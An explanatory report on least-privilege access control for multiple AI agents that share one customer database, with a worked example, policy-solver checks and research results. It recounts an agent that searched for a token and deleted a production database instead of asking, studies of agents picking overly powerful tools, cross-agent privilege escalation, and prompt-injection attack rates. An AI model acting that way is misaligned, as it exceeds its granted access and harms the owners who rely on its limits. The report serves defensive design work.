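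None of this guidance is binding. The agencies describe it as general material, and much of it is stricter than most companies are likely to be. For example, they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a company that took this literally would probably not let four agents edit its customer database. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice against broad access in an August 2026 notice, after an incident in which an agent got around its instructions.

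For controls in general, the joint guidance refers organisations to the Zero Trust Architecture of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which PCI DSS also cites. Under that approach, a system checks every request instead of trusting an account because of an earlier check. This fixes the problem of permissions that somebody approved once and never reviewed, but it would not have prevented the lost update on customer 4417, where every request was permitted.

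The six agencies do consider systems with several agents. They warn that errors spread from one agent to the next, that a compromised agent can mislead others that trust it, and that investigators may be unable to tell which of several cooperating agents caused a wrong record. They recommend testing agents both with and without other agents present. A July notice (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)) also lists complex interactions between multiple agents as a difficulty. But the joint guidance covers agents that work together or send each other messages, and it does not discuss agents that different teams set up separately and that write to the same system. For example, it recommends a unified log of all interactions between agents. The quote agent and the Friday agent never exchange a message, so that log would be empty while they overwrote each other's discounts.

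The payment-card industry has so far kept its binding rules separate from its advice on AI. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* mention agents that act on their own behalf, but they are high-level principles for companies to consider. The standard itself may change, since the council has begun work on the next version, according to its *Request for Comments*. Companies had from 3 June to 20 July to comment on the current version, according to the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). A requirement to list every account that can change a given set of card data would fit easily with the existing rules.

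### Reviews between dates

If reviews happen every six months, an overlap that begins at a random time lasts three months on average before the next review. In that time, the quote agent and the Friday agent could send conflicting prices to dozens of customers. Some events should therefore trigger an immediate review.

| Event | Who can notice it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An account gains write access or wider rights | the system owner, from the permission log | the account against the system's other writers |
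| Somebody connects an agent to an employee's login | an administrator, if the application records connected programs | the agent against the system's other writers |
| An administrator widens a group's or blueprint's rights | the directory's administrator | every system that its members can now change |
| A sponsor leaves or changes jobs | the personnel department | who will answer for the agent, and whether anyone still needs it |
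| An agent's task or tools change | the sponsor | its own rights, then the other writers to the same fields |
| An agent's task ends | the sponsor | that its access has gone, including any borrowed keys |
| An agent runs after a long gap | the system owner, from the activity log | whether it was due, and who started it |

PCI DSS requires a company to revoke people's access immediately when they leave. An agent that uses its sponsor's login therefore stops when the sponsor leaves, perhaps halfway through a batch of changes, while an agent with its own machine account keeps running without a sponsor. The personnel department should tell the identity team before the sponsor's last working day, so that someone can take over the agent or shut it down between runs.

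New write access is the easiest event to automate, because the shared system has to process the grant and can notify its owner. A changed task is the hardest. If the sales manager adds one sentence to the Friday agent's instructions telling it to offer 5% off to anyone who hesitates, the agent starts editing discounts with the same permissions as before. The system owner will find out only if the manager mentions it or somebody notices the new discounts in the log.

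## Least privilege worked through: two agents on one customer database

Least privilege aims to keep companies from granting excess rights, whereas access reviews catch those rights afterward. The sales company shows how well this works when two agents share a database. The example is constructed, so its numbers illustrate the method and are not measurements.

The quote agent follows up unanswered quotes and may add a discount. The Friday agent tidies the sales pipeline by closing dead deals, writing to customers who have gone quiet, and reassigning deals whose salesperson has left. A third agent copies visitors' details from trade fairs into the database, and nobody at the company remembers it. The employee who built it left in March. An administrator disabled his login but overlooked a key he had created, which the agent still uses.

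Twelve fields of each customer record matter here: status, discount, quote expiry, next contact date, notes, email address, phone number, salesperson, marketing consent (whether the customer has agreed to receive advertising), credit limit, payment terms and tax number.

### From permissions to effective write access

The database's permission list gives the quote agent's account access to two fields and the sales manager access to every field. It also includes a key that nobody recognises. The list is longer once inherited and borrowed rights are included.

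| Agent (sponsor) | Own account | Inherited | Borrowed | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote agent (operations lead) | status, discount | quote expiry, next contact date, notes | email address, marketing consent | 7 |
| Friday agent (sales manager) | none | none | all twelve, through the manager's login | 12 |
| Import agent (unknown) | none | none | status, notes, email address, phone number, salesperson, marketing consent, through the old key | 6 |

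The quote agent inherits write access to three fields from a group called "sales assistants". It sends its emails through the company's mailing application, whose account can also correct email addresses and record consent. The application does what the agent requests, so the agent's access includes both of those fields.

The quote agent's own account covers two fields for each of 3,000 customers, so it overlaps with the Friday agent on 6,000 fields. The group adds three fields for each of the same customers, or 9,000. The mailing application adds two fields for each of all 40,000 customers, or 80,000. The total overlap is therefore 95,000 fields, almost sixteen times the 6,000 on the permission list.

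Even that may be too low, because an agent can pick up credentials it has never used. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. In April 2026, a start-up discovered how far its coding agent's reach extended when the agent deleted the company's production database.

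The company was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a private area for testing code. It encountered a credential mismatch. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help, and searched the code for a token that would let it.

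The agent found a token meant for managing web domains. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as writing that nothing had warned the company of the token's "blanket authority" over the hosting platform. The host, Railway (2026), describes it as a long-lived token for the whole account. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that users who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

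PocketOS's agent needed access only to the staging environment, but a file it could read also gave it access to production. To find the true W(a), a company therefore has to look for keys in the files, settings and stored conversations that each agent can read. Suppose the old key is also in a shared folder that the quote agent can open. The quote agent could then change nine fields instead of seven, six of them for all 40,000 customers.

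### What a policy analyser can prove

Three agents and twelve fields fit on a sheet of paper, but a few hundred policies with conditions and exceptions need software. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that writes an agent's rights as rules about tool calls. One rule might let the agent set a discount if the percentage is 10 or less. A(P) is the set of all calls that a policy P permits, and a revised policy P′ grants nothing new if

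A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The revision widens the agent's rights if some call satisfies P′ but not P. There are too many possible values to try every call, so Progent turns both policies into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's tool for examining access policies, uses the same kind of reasoning. Before an administrator applies a changed policy, the tool can check whether it permits anything the current one does not.

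Both checks compare two versions of one policy. To find a write overlap, the system owner has to compare the policies of two agents, and it is easy to ask the solver the wrong question. Suppose the quote agent may set discounts from 6% to 10% and the Friday agent from 1% to 5%. No single call is open to both, so a search for shared calls finds nothing, yet either agent can overwrite the other's discount. The right search is for one customer *c* and one field *f* that both can change, whatever values they write:

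∃ c, f, v, v′ : Φ_Q(c, f, v) ∧ Φ_F(c, f, v′),

where Φ_Q and Φ_F are the formulas for the two agents' policies. The solver might return the discount of customer 4417, with 10% from the quote agent and 5% from the Friday agent. If one agent could change only northern customers and the other only southern ones, it would prove that they have no overlap, at least until somebody moved a customer from north to south.

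A proof like this covers only the policies given to the solver. PocketOS could have proved that its agent's own rights stopped at the staging environment, and the proof would have been correct but would not have helped. The solver also assumes that each tool does only what its name describes, so a rule that allows "update status" looks narrow even if the tool replaces the whole record. IAM Access Analyzer examines AWS policies, so it does not cover the rights that a customer database grants to its own users. No solver can determine whether an agent needs the rights its policy grants.

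*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyzes several enterprise agents together at design time to find combinations of permissions that warrant an approval step or a redesign. It seems to focus on permissions that become dangerous in combination, such as one agent's access to confidential data and another's access to outgoing email. Searching for two agents that can write to the same field would be a simpler version of the same analysis.

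### Ranking the shared fields

Nine of the twelve fields have at least two writers, and in every case the sponsors differ or nobody knows one of them. Research on agent permissions offers some ready-made weights. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, uses 3, 2 and 1 for permissions of high, medium and low risk. Weights for kinds of operation don't help here, because every change to a field is a write. The system owner has to judge the fields themselves, for example on this scale:

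| Points | Reversibility | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | somebody can restore the old value before it matters | a nuisance |
| 2 | people have probably acted on the wrong value | lost money or a lost sale with one customer |
| 3 | the change sets off something that nobody can take back | legal trouble, or losses across many customers |

The score is the product of the two numbers. When scores tie, fields the import agent can change come first, because nobody can explain what it will do to them.

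| Field | Agents that can change it | Reversibility × harm | What a wrong value does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing consent | all three | 3 × 3 = 9 | the company advertises to people who have refused |
| Email address | all three | 3 × 2 = 6 | a stranger receives the quote |
| Discount | quote, Friday | 3 × 2 = 6 | the customer holds an offer at the wrong price |
| Status | all three | 2 × 2 = 4 | nobody follows up, or two agents do |
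| Quote expiry | quote, Friday | 2 × 2 = 4 | a live offer lapses |
| Salesperson | Friday, import | 2 × 1 = 2 | the wrong colleague works on the deal |
| Phone number | Friday, import | 1 × 2 = 2 | a call fails until somebody restores the number |
| Next contact date | quote, Friday | 2 × 1 = 2 | an email goes out early or late |
| Notes | all three | 1 × 1 = 1 | an entry goes missing |

Marketing consent scores highest, which matters more than the scores in the middle of the table. Another owner might score those differently, but that would hardly matter. Neither sponsor would have named marketing consent, since neither agent has any reason to change it.

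The ranking covers only overlaps, so it leaves out the credit limit, payment terms and tax number, which only the Friday agent can change. That agent doesn't need them either, and it could set a wrong credit limit without any other agent's involvement. Finding unneeded permissions like these requires checking what each agent needs.

### A remedy for each field

The system owner first disables the import agent's old key, because that agent has no sponsor to defend its access and the step is easy to reverse. The phone number and salesperson fields then have one writer each, and seven fields are still shared. The Friday agent gets its own account in place of the manager's login, and the owner goes through those seven fields with both sponsors.

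| Field | Remedy | Who can change it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing consent | remove the right from every agent | the mailing application, when a customer subscribes or unsubscribes |
| Email address, phone number | remove the right from every agent | sales staff |
| Quote expiry | name one writer | the quote agent |
| Discount | let the other agent only propose | the quote agent |
| Status, next contact date | put both agents behind one service | both agents, through the service |
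| Notes | accept the overlap and record who decides | both agents, which can add entries but not edit them |

The owner first removes the rights that no task uses, because removing them disrupts no work. The quote agent does need to send emails, so the owner replaces its connection to the mailing application with a function that can only send follow-up emails.

Naming one writer means another agent loses a permission it could use. The Friday agent, for example, could usefully end a quote when it closes a dead deal. Instead, it can mark the deal as lost, and the quote agent, which extends quotes for interested customers, can act on that.

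The sales manager wants the Friday agent to offer a 5% discount to customers who hesitate. Under the new arrangement, the agent enters each suggested discount in a separate list, and the operations lead accepts or rejects it. If she never reads the list, hesitant customers get no discount. That is safer than having two prices for one customer, though the sales manager may disagree.

Both agents need to change the status and the next contact date, because both email customers and must record it. The company builds a small service with one main function, which claims a customer for a follow-up. The service checks that nobody has contacted the customer in the past seven days, sets the status to "contacted" and picks the next contact date, all in one conditional write. The agent sends its email only after the claim succeeds. If it crashes before sending, the customer hears nothing until the next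 contact date, when either agent can try again. Because somebody has to maintain the service, it makes sense for fields that often cause trouble but would be excessive for the notes.

The owner accepts the overlap on the notes and records that the system owner settles disputes. Contradictory entries are a nuisance, but neither agent can erase the other's.

The quote agent can now change five fields and the Friday agent four. Both can change the same three fields for 3,000 customers, assuming all of those customers also have open deals. The overlap therefore falls from 95,000 fields to 9,000, and changes to 6,000 of those go through the service.

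### Limits on the rights that remain

A quote agent that needs to set discounts can still set wrong ones, on purpose or by mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply least privilege, each of which further limits the quote agent.

| Level | Limit on the quote agent |
|---|---|
| Tools it can see | claim a customer, send a follow-up, set a discount, extend a quote, add a note |
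| Whether the current step needs the tool | it can set a discount only for a customer it has claimed |
| Arguments | a discount of at most 10%, an extension of at most 14 days |
| Data it gets back | no credit limit, payment terms or tax number |
| Authority it passes to a sub-agent | one customer at a time |

Limits on an agent's arguments, such as a refund amount, need a check that the agent can't influence. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a post by a company that sells login and permission services, describes a support agent that may refund up to $50. The permission system stores that limit with the agent's permission and refuses a request for $75. If the request included its own limit, the system would still use the stored one, so a confused agent can't raise its own limit.

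A limit on each request still lets an agent make many requests, so the company also needs a cap on their number. If the agent gives a discount of up to *d* to *n* customers whose quotes are worth *q* on average, the most it can give away is

n × q × d.

If each customer has a quote of €2,000, an agent with no limits that offers all 3,000 customers a 100% discount gives away €6 million. The 10% limit reduces that to €600,000, and adding a cap of 60 customers a day limits the loss to €12,000 a day. A cap does little against an action that needs only one request, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

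Short-lived credentials limit how long a right lasts. In Auth0's design, the software around the language model first checks the planned action against the rules. It then obtains a token that covers only that action and that customer and expires within minutes. The model never holds the token. With credentials like these, the import agent would have stopped working soon after its builder left, and the token in PocketOS's code would probably have expired before the agent found it. All of this requires separate identities, because the company can't set a limit for an agent that signs in as the sales manager. Neither agent gets administrator rights, which Anthropic's agents had used to lock each other out. Agents that can edit each other's settings can also widen each other's rights, as Willison reports in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025), so the company also has to keep those settings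 out of their reach.

That leaves actions nobody can undo, which many companies want a person to approve. Auth0 describes a request that shows the exact amount, customer and order on the approver's phone. The agent gets a token for that one action if the approver agrees, and nothing happens if the approver doesn't reply.

Routine human approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test in which one permission request in each session was secretly a dangerous command. People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic check stopped 937. Using both would have stopped 943, because people caught only 6 that the automatic check missed. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

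Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and software testers clicking through a coding session differ a lot from an operations lead who sees one large discount on her phone. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. If the quote agent sends 40 follow-ups a day, requiring approval for each one means 200 requests a week, while requiring it only for discounts above 10% might mean five.

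### What research systems gain and what they block

Most measurements of these mechanisms concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Progent uses a language model to draft a policy from the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. Its solver automatically applies revisions that only narrow the agent's rights and requests approval for those that widen them. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB.

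Shi and colleagues got these figures with an approver that accepted every expansion of the agent's rights, to simulate a careless user. A policy drafted at the start and never revised cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and careful human review cut it to zero. Only 6% of revisions expanded the agent's rights and needed approval. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

In Noyan's study, permission limits blocked much more work. He trained a small model to predict, from a task's description, which of 15 permissions the task needs, rather than writing a policy by hand for each task. The data were 600 invented tasks at a fictional company, with 100 kept for testing. Compared with granting every permission, limits by department removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk, and adding the model's predictions raised that to 84.4%.

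However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but left almost twice as much excess access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants must be correct. No setting of either model met both conditions.

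He also tested fixed rules that forbid certain combinations, such as reading the database and making web requests. He meant them as a safety net in case an attacker got past the model, so he applied them to everything a department may do.

| Department | Weighted permissions removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |

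Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both halves of the forbidden combination. Noyan suggests checking for the combination when an agent that has used one half first tries to use the other, but has not tested this. The study has one author and small, synthetic data, so its percentages won't carry over to a real company. The pattern probably will, because a rule based on what an agent might do has to block many agents that would never do it.

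The elastic design by Parkinson and colleagues would run into the same trouble with the quote agent. In it, an agent holds very little access at rest and borrows more for short periods, at a price paid from a budget. The price is multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already held in the session. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. An agent that has read a customer's reply pays 1.5 times the basic price. Once it has also read confidential records it pays 3 times, and it cannot then buy the right to send an email or change a record at any price.

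But the quote agent's whole job is reading replies, looking up customers and writing back. The company would have to give up one part, perhaps by letting the agent see that a customer has replied but not what the reply contains. Parkinson and colleagues propose the design but have not measured whether agents would respond to the prices.

Agents tend to take more power than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents several tools that could each complete a task, some more powerful than necessary. According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary, 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. The benchmark also tests whether agents switch to stronger tools after a temporary failure, much as the agent at PocketOS did after its credential failed. The benchmark's scenarios were simulated and used small sets of interchangeable tools.

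*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added each tool's level of power to its description. The rate at which agents chose needlessly powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, the agents mainly waited longer before escalating. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better, but even the best combination completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

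Training can also teach a model to avoid using authority that a task doesn't require. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way on 1,500 tasks, and its uses of excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% on tasks it had not seen. These figures come from the training run they selected, and they say that training does not replace permission checks.

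None of these studies counted how often two agents with different sponsors damage each other's work. The Progent evaluation included a team of agents, but all of them acted for one user under one policy. Its results show how well a company can keep an agent to its task. They are useful for the six fields that the sales company removed from the overlap, but are little help with the three that remain.

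### When both tasks need the same field

Write N(a) for the set of fields that agent *a* needs for its task. Perfect least privilege means W(a) = N(a) for every agent, and the overlap between two perfectly restricted agents is

N(a) ∩ N(b).

Here the overlap consists of status, next contact date and notes. Tightening either agent's policy can't shrink it further, because it follows from the decision to have two agents write to the same customers. The company could reduce it only by changing the tasks, for example by letting the Friday agent tidy deals and leaving all emails to the quote agent.

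For customer 4417, the narrower rights protect the 10% discount but don't prevent a duplicate email. Both agents are allowed to contact the customer and have good reason to. Only the service stops the slower agent, by refusing its claim.

The formula also requires somebody to write down N(a), which is often impossible before an agent starts work. In Progent's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email, so nobody can know which tools the task needs until the agent opens it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) argues more generally that permission systems assume a known set of resources, whereas an agent's actions and data emerge as it works. The instruction "Tidy the pipeline" is about as vague. If the Friday agent learns from a note that two customers have merged, tidying would mean changing a tax number.

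A company can respond by giving agents narrow permissions and approving extensions, as Progent does. But the approver then has to decide while an agent is waiting, and sees only one request. The sales manager would reasonably approve the change of tax number without knowing that the billing agent was about to print the old one on an invoice. The list of a field's writers and readers, which a system owner compiles for access reviews, would be most useful to the approver when such a request arrives.

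Short-lived credentials could partly solve this problem, though none of these designs seems to use them that way. A program that issues a credential for each task has a record of which agents currently have write access to which records. It could refuse the Friday agent a credential for customer 4417 while the quote agent has one, or at least notify both sponsors. The database would still need a version check on each write, since the Friday agent might use a credential issued at 10:06 to save a value it read at 10:00.
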